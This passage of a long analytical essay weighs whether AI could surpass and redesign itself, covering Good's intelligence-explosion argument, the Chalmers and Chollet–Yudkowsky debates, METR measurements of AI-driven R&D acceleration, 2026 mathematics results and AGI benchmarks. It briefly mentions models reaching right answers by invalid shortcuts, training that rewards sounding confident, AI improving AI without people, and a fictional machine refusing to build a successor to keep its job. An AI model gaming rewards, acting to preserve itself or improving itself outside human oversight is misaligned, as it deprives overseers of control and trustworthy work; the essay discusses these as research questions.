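All these experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself, not with people. If a model proves a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove, it has surpassed them at that task, whether training gave it a new ability or made it likely to succeed where it once had a one-in-a-billion chance. That dispute matters here mainly because resolving it could help show how far the method can go.

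### When nobody can check the answer

Like Ashby's searches, learning from results depends on a reliable test of success, and a correct final answer doesn't always indicate good work. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding right answers doesn't ensure that the written reasoning leads to the answer, or that the model used that reasoning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that also rewarding correct steps made models less likely to reach answers by invalid shortcuts, but someone or something must check each step.

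No program can check whether an essay is wise or a piece of advice is good. Developers can instead ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and use its scores as the reward. People can often recognise better work than they could produce, just as a restaurant critic who cooks badly can recognise a good meal, so a model may still come to write better than its judges. But the reward model imitates human judgement, so human ability limits the model again once the judges can no longer tell which answer is better. If most of them then favour the more confident answer, training will teach the model to sound confident, and asking more people won't help because they share the same mistake.

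Learning from how advice turns out is usually too slow, as it was for Ashby's plan to search for economic policies. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of nearly five million games in three days, but a model that advises a government on how to teach reading might get only one result in ten years.

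## If a machine surpassed its makers, would it design better machines still?

People designed the training procedures that made AlphaGo Zero and today's language models capable. If a machine became better than people at designing such procedures, it might build a more capable successor, which might build another. Good argued that machines would take over the job of designing machines. Turing had forecast in 1951, for other reasons, that thinking machines would soon outstrip people.

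### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument takes only a few lines:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine would be far better at it than any person.
3. It could therefore design machines even better than itself.
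4. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

People design computers in teams, so the argument for the third step works only if the first machine is a better designer than the whole team that built it. If it is, and it was the best machine the team could design, its own best design should be better than itself. But Good's definition compares the machine with individuals. A machine could be a better engineer than each of the 500 people who built it and still be worse than all of them working together.

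The step also assumes that there is room for improvement. A better engineer can usually build a better steam engine, but the laws of thermodynamics limit how much work any engine can get from a given amount of heat. As designs approach that limit, even a brilliant engineer can improve them only slightly.

Good did address how quickly intelligence might grow. In 1962 B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought that spending twice as much would probably make it ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation to support this estimate and did not say what doubling the cost again would achieve.

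He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but closer about the design, since he expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly from rewards and punishments.

To start the process, a machine would only have to be better than its makers at making machines. A program that wrote better learning programs than they could might start it even if it was very bad at poetry or negotiation.

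### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

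He allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. All three hold only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A war, a government ban, or a machine's lack of interest in building a successor might do this. Good had mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job.

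Whether the second premise holds depends on how people create the first AI. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning procedure once they have a version that works. Improving other methods may not produce greater intelligence. Chalmers points out that better sex would not make our babies geniuses, and that more accurate copies of a human brain would not be more intelligent than the original.

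The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the most intelligent machine a team can build is 10 per cent more intelligent than the team. According to the thesis, the machine can then design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than the team's best design, which is the machine itself. The same reasoning applies to the successor.

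Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with an ability, such as programming, that machines can use to build other machines with more of that ability. If programming ability grew in this way, other abilities would grow only as far as they depend on it or correlate with it. Machines that program better might soon build better scientists, but it is less clear that they would build wiser judges.

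Whether gains are proportionate depends partly on how one measures them. Suppose four generations of machines score 100, 110, 121 and 133 on a design test, so that each is about 10 per cent better than the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines show gains of about 2 per cent that slowly shrink. Chalmers therefore requires a measure that fits our ordinary sense of greater intelligence. That is reasonable, but such a measure is hard to find, as Legg and Hutter's formula showed.

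### Why everything depends on returns

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to the thesis. A 10 per cent gain in one generation might lead to a 5 per cent gain in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after. The table compares this pattern with two others and gives each machine's ability as a multiple of the starting level.

| Gain in successive generations | After 4 generations | After 8 | After 50 |
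|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 1.46 | 2.14 | 117 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

With constant gains, ability doubles in about eight generations. When each gain is half the one before, the total gain never passes about 21 per cent. In the middle row, each gain is 10 per cent divided by the number of the generation. Ability has no upper limit there, but it takes about 620 generations to double. After four generations, ability is still almost the same in the two lower rows, so it would be hard to tell from a short record of progress whether a process has a ceiling.

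Chalmers doubts that returns would shrink this quickly. He argues that small differences in design ability among people have large effects, and contrasts Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. But this example shows only that a difference in ability can matter greatly once. Later improvements to computers have taken far more people than the first designs did.

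The pace of improvement depends on how long each generation takes as well as on the size of the gains. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, which assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work. Once machines do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the machines are now twice as fast, and the third takes six months. All the doublings would fit within four years, although physical limits would eventually stop the process. If each generation instead took twice as long as the last, starting from one year, eight generations would take 255 years, even with a full 10 per cent gain each time.

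*Against the singularity hypothesis* separates three parts of such predictions: a quantity that grows, a claim that its growth accelerates, and a claim that this leads to a break in human history. If each generation of machines improved on the last by 10 per cent but took thirty years, growth might accelerate without causing such a break. Machines might also need a minimum level of design ability before the process could start, just as von Neumann thought an automaton needed a minimum size to build its equal.

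### Has anyone designed a greater intelligence alone?

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible. One of his reasons, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes, is that no single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He thought any superhuman AI would be the work of civilisation, through countless people and their books, computers and mathematics. In his view, the new machine would be no more able than one person to design something greater than itself. It would help civilisation keep improving AI at a steady pace.

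Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arguing that a single mind can sometimes outdo a very large group. He pointed out that civilisation had put enormous effort into Go, and that AlphaGo Zero went beyond all of it in three days. He also cited a chess game in which Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum.

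These examples refute any general rule that one system can't get further than civilisation, but they don't show that designing AI is like Go. A Go program gets a clear result at the end of every game, and each game takes few resources. Thousands of people choosing one chess move together are also a poor model of a laboratory, where people can divide up the work.

Chollet is right that civilisation is the designer, so Good's comparison with "any man" is too weak a test. But a machine wouldn't have to repeat everything civilisation has done. It would start with the same books and programs as its makers, and would only have to take the next step better or faster than they could. It could also run as thousands of copies. It would therefore have to outperform the team that would otherwise design its successor, which is harder than outperforming one person but much easier than outperforming civilisation.

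### Does the environment set the limit?

Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and noted that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities. He thought that improving an agent's brain alone can't make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone can't raise a factory's output. If brains were the main limit, he thought, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't.

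Yudkowsky accepted that a learner needs some experience, but denied that it must need a lot. He also thought we can't learn much about what is possible from differences among people, since even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. He argued that the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets was no evidence that humans couldn't reach the Moon. This seems a good answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. But the step from chimpanzees to humans happened through evolution, so it is weak evidence of how much a machine would gain by redesigning itself.

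Chollet's evidence from science bears more directly on returns. Better science produces better instruments and methods, which should speed up later science. Yet he judged that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history. He blamed bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from scratch, whereas machines could copy what earlier machines knew. Copying might remove one cause of the slowdown, but it would not help if later discoveries are harder to make. In that case, one would expect steady progress even from a growing number of scientists.

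Chollet went further and claimed that self-improving systems in general don't grow exponentially. Yudkowsky replied, correctly, that the world economy does. But an economy that grows 3 per cent a year takes more than twenty years to double, so exponential growth can be slow.

In a later post, Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Eventually the ball is so nearly a sphere that any further improvement is marginal. Towell quotes and disputes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. The comparison matches the bottom row of the table, but it doesn't show how close human intelligence already is to the limit. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought human minds close to it. Even a machine that already thought as efficiently as possible could still get faster or run as more copies.

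### Waiting for experiments

Chollet argued that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. In AI research, the likely bottlenecks are experiments and the computing power to run them. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for results. A machine that thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait just as long for results, so the research would go only about twice as fast.

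Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times as fast, progress might be fifty times as fast, even with the same computers. For this simple calculation to give that result, waiting for computers could take up no more than about 2 per cent of the original time. He expected the researchers to adapt by running smaller experiments that needed less computing power. The disagreement is therefore about how far better thinking can replace computing power. Machine researchers also use computing power, which leaves less for their experiments unless someone builds more.

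### How fast are the machines improving?

The nonprofit METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

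The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

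A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Performance in real work may be lower too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, using an 80 per cent success rate. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as the horizon for Google's.

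Even a perfectly measured horizon would show only how fast models are improving, not why. Companies have been spending more on computing power and staff, which could produce rapid improvement even if AI contributed nothing to its own design.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the cause more directly, using the company's internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,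 and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

If METR is right, machines are already helping to produce better machines. But a doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or a one-time speedup. If AI tools double the speed of research only once, models will keep improving at twice the old rate. An explosion requires the better models to raise the rate again, and their successors to raise it further.

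### Carrying out research and choosing it

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer have to supply the method. But Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals, and Anthropic describes this as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

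Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in METR's November tests. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Programs cannot easily check either kind of work, so using rewards to train models on it is harder than using them to train models on coding or mathematics.

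A shortage of computing power holds research back more when judgement is poor. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 experiments and has to choose each from a pair of ideas, one good and one bad. People who are right 80 per cent of the time pick 80 good experiments, while a model that is right 60 per cent of the time picks 60. The model would need enough computing power for about 33 more experiments to reach 80 good ones.

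These results suggest that the proportionality thesis may hold for only some parts of design. Machines have become much better at writing code and running experiments, but they still lag behind people at deciding what is worth investigating. Unless machines improve at this too, people will have to keep making those decisions, and further gains in coding and experimentation will speed up research less and less.

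### Forecasts from the same evidence

Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, possibly less than a year away. He also quoted a post by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research there could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

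Both forecasts extend a recent trend, so they assume that returns will not fall. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that research could still hit a bottleneck. Naam notes that from June to October 2026, the horizon for OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If work inside the companies is the better guide, full automation is further away than these forecasts suggest.

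Even short-term forecasts are difficult. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, Cotra called the guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's figure in November was 27 hours, fairly close to the original guess, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

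## In which kinds of work do machines now surpass people?

A machine can surpass people at other work without designing its successor. Machines first did so at board games, where every game ends in a clear result. In 2026 they began to solve famous mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve, but they still miscounted the objects in a picture.

### Backgammon, checkers and chess

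Samuel's checkers program beat its own programmer in the 1950s, but no program beat a reigning world champion at a board game until July 1979. That month in Monte Carlo, BKG 9.8, a backgammon program written by the computer scientist Hans Berliner, defeated Luigi Villa, who had just won the world title, by seven points to one. Backgammon has 21 different rolls of the dice and often about twenty ways to play each one, so the program couldn't look far ahead. It scored the position after each legal move, using formulas that Berliner had devised.

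After the program beat Villa, the best specialist, in one short match, Berliner studied the moves and concluded that Villa had played better but had worse dice. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM used self-play to train a neural network called TD-Gammon, which played almost as well as the best players. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices.

In checkers, Schaeffer's program Chinook challenged Marion Tinsley, who had lost only a handful of serious games in forty years. Tinsley won their 1992 match by four games to two, with 33 draws. In the 1994 rematch, he withdrew because of illness after six draws, so Chinook took the title without beating him. Chinook combined a deep search with a database of exact results for endgames with few pieces. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and Chinook could then play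 without ever losing.

Kasparov beat an early version of Deep Blue 4–2 at chess in 1996 and lost to an improved one 3½–2½ the next year. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and grandmasters had helped IBM's engineers tune how it scored them. A narrow win over six games didn't prove that it was stronger than Kasparov, but AlphaZero and its successors are far stronger than every human player.

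### Problems that no mathematician had solved

An open mathematical problem is a hard test for a machine because everyone who has tried to solve it has failed. William McCune's theorem prover passed such a test as early as 1996, when it settled an algebra question from the 1930s. Such successes stayed rare until 2026.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made eighty years earlier. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with neighbours one unit apart, almost every point has four partners at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. A finer grid gives more pairs. If neighbours are a fifth of a unit apart, a point's partners are five steps away along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other. Each point then has 12 partners, which makes about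 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/65 there are 36 partners and about 18n pairs.

The number of partners grows without limit as the grid gets bigger, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could do much better, and the model proved that some can. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* counts the result as a significant autonomous contribution by an AI system.

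The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about formulas that move points. For example, one rule moves (x, y) to (x + y², y), so (1, 2) goes to (5, 2). This rule changes the shape of a small region but not its area. Another rule undoes it by moving (u, v) to (u − v², v), which takes (5, 2) back to (1, 2). The conjecture was that if formulas use only addition and multiplication, and change the size of every small region by the same factor, then other formulas that use only those operations can undo them.

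By July 2026, someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which also makes the conjecture false in all higher dimensions but doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. The counterexample is a set of formulas that sends two different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Anyone can check this by working out the stretching factor and putting the two points into the formulas. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao found that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

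The best-known result of the year is about prime numbers. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes there are below any number x, and the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the formula's error is never much more than the square root of x. In October an OpenAI model proved, in a 199-page paper, that the error is at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that allows an error of about 10^14, while the Riemann hypothesis allows only about 10^8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found by working with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the announcement was four pages long and the formal proof in Lean ran to 17 million lines.

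OpenAI's October result was one of hundreds that the company released on a single day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. They estimate that the computing for a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000.

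Many of the proofs apply known methods where nobody had thought to use them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks, from a paper with Sabine Braun, in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. The model may have learned the trick from people, but nobody had used it to solve either problem.

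### Counting what the machines solved

To check whether the 372 solved problems were mostly obscure, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved, whether by mathematicians or machines. In the previous six months, 32 had been resolved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

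The ranking measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, not how hard or important it is. *Q* (2026), an analysis of how far AI has sped up discovery, calls the number of solved problems on existing lists a crude metric. The count also includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. But it is unlikely to include problems with overlooked older proofs, because the problems ranked are among the most discussed in mathematics. Less prominent lists are more prone to this mistake. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years before.

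These results show machines surpassing everyone on particular problems, not at mathematics as a whole. OpenAI's model produced a result for only about one in eleven of the problems it tried. Good mathematicians also choose problems, explain ideas and develop theories. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected practical uses to follow once people understood the new ideas and could build on them.

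### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

Some of the models that solve such problems fail at questions most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 of these questions. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word is in a neon sign.

The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times, then calculated how often a model was right on a single try and how often it would answer every question in a family correctly four times, which takes sixteen correct answers.

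| | Right on a single try | All sixteen answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| People | 90.8% | Not measured |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries but averaged about 86 per cent on the stricter measure. If a model were right 98 per cent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only 72 per cent of the time. The best models do better than that because their mistakes cluster on a few questions.

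About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More time to reason hardly helped with these errors. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort lowered its score on the stricter measure by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on picture questions.

The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable. On single tries, the best models were more accurate than the people, who worked without calculators or other tools and answered only the original question in each family. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least three of four people had got it right and some model had got it wrong, which favoured the people. Nobody tested whether a person could give sixteen correct answers in a row. During the selection, three of four people answered a question about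 an event that had never happened by naming a real treaty.

The kinds of exam question that people got right most often tended to be the ones models got wrong. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

### Paid work, judged against a professional's

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do jobs that clients pay for, using 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Half had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few had taken over 100. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's score is the percentage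 of projects on which most of them say yes.

In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent, or one project in forty. Agents delivered corrupted files, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch, and a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. They did best at writing, sound effects, logos and simple interactive charts. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. The next-best models in its comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about 21 per cent.

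So the professional's work was still better on most of the projects. The index also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or physical work. Mazeika and colleagues point out that even an agent with a perfect score might do worse than people at those jobs.

The professionals set a high standard, however, because each did only the kind of project they specialise in. An architect who also had to design a video game and mix a soundtrack would probably fail at most of the 240 projects too. A machine that can do two-fifths of such varied work may therefore already be ahead of a single person, though it is behind all the professionals together.

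### What an uneven record means

A machine that proves theorems but miscounts mugs has not surpassed people in every kind of work, but no person can match it at everything it does well. Judging which is more intelligent requires deciding how much each kind of work counts, as Legg and Hutter's measure does with its weights.

The weights should also depend on how much harm a mistake does. OpenAI's model failed on more than 3,600 problems, but mathematicians still gained hundreds of results, because failed attempts wasted only computing time and a proof checker can reject a bad proof. A nurse who misreads one drug label in fifty can't make up for it by reading the other forty-nine correctly. A machine can therefore be better than every mathematician at finding certain proofs and still be a worse choice than an ordinary careful person for reading labels.

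### The critic who asked for Fermat's last theorem

Sceptics have often named a task that would convince them, then chosen another once a machine could do it. Armer described a critic in the early 1960s who would not accept that machines think until one had proved Fermat's last theorem. No human had proved it by then either, so everyone alive at the time would also have failed this test.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. In November the company reported that its newer model had done the same job in 30 hours. But Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. The agents had to turn a known argument into steps a program could check and fill in what mathematicians had left out. That is difficult work, but Armer's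 critic could fairly say that it wasn't what he had asked for.

He would find it harder to dismiss the Riemann hypothesis, which was just as famous in the 1960s and had been open longer than most of the problems he might have picked. He could still ask for a proof that a machine had found alone, since a mathematician worked with Claude on this one. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture meets that demand, though the problem is less famous. If he had wanted to see a machine solve a great problem that people couldn't, the results of 2026 come very close, and it is hard to see why he would hold out.

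### When changing the test is fair

People sometimes have good reasons to change the test. In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter was wrong about what chess requires, so it made sense to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. ELIZA's results in Jones and Bergen's experiment showed that short conversations have a similar weakness as a test.

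A test is a good sign of general intelligence only if nothing much narrower can pass it. Critics can fairly drop a test if they can point to the narrow method that passed it, as they could with Deep Blue's search. But if they drop it only because a machine has passed, they are protecting their conclusion from the evidence.

Exams written for people have a related problem. Someone who passes a medical exam can usually also take a patient's history, because these abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not in a machine. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) calls it "fundamentally misleading" to measure AI with tests of human ability. If so, a low score is no better as evidence than a high one. Humanity's Last Exam asks specialist questions, such as how to translate an ancient inscription. The best score was 8 per cent in early 2025, and by November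 2026 Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2 per cent using tools.

Some mathematicians now say the value of their work lies in something other than proofs. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Thurston died in 2012, so he did not adopt this view in response to machines' success. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, responds to the new results by arguing that mathematicians should decide which mathematics is worth doing. That is mainly a claim about who should choose, and it would still make sense if machines could choose well.

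### Has AI reached human-level intelligence?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, argue that it has. Two of them are philosophers, one is a computer scientist and one is a linguist. In a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

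1. People have general intelligence, although nobody is good at everything.
2. We recognise it in a person from what they can do in many different areas, without asking for perfection or for abilities beyond other people's.
3. The same kind of evidence should count for a machine.
4. Today's language models supply that evidence.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argue that current models have reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third because hardly any people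 reach it. Their evidence, in an extract in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, includes GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's experiment, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and scientific hypotheses that experiments have confirmed.

They also call it dogma rather than science when sceptics always predict that machines will fail just beyond what they can currently do. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had made the claim earlier, comparing language models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could already be programmed for almost any calculation. On this view, later models will be much better, but they will not be the first general ones.

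The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes some details of the argument but objects more to the question. It points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. This matters because many people use AGI to mean a machine that can do most paid work. A model that could converse well on any subject would have general intelligence in one sense, but it could still be unable to finish most freelance projects.

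The third step of the argument is also open to doubt. We can infer more from an olympiad medal about a teenager than about a model, because a teenager who can win one can also count mugs, while a model may not be able to. Chen and colleagues can reply that they rely on many kinds of evidence, not a single exam. That reply works well for knowledge, conversation and short problems. It worked less well in February for jobs that take a professional several days, because the best published score on the Remote Labor Index at that time was 2.5 per cent, from the index's original test. An ordinary freelancer would also fail at most of those projects but would succeed in at least one field, whereas the agents failed at nearly everything in most fields.

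By November the score was 41.3 per cent, and that objection was much weaker. The claim is now reasonable if "human-level" means about as capable as an ordinary person at most intellectual work done on a computer, and if one accepts that machines will make different mistakes from people. In mathematics, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis exceeds what Chen and colleagues asked for, since few people in history have produced anything comparable.
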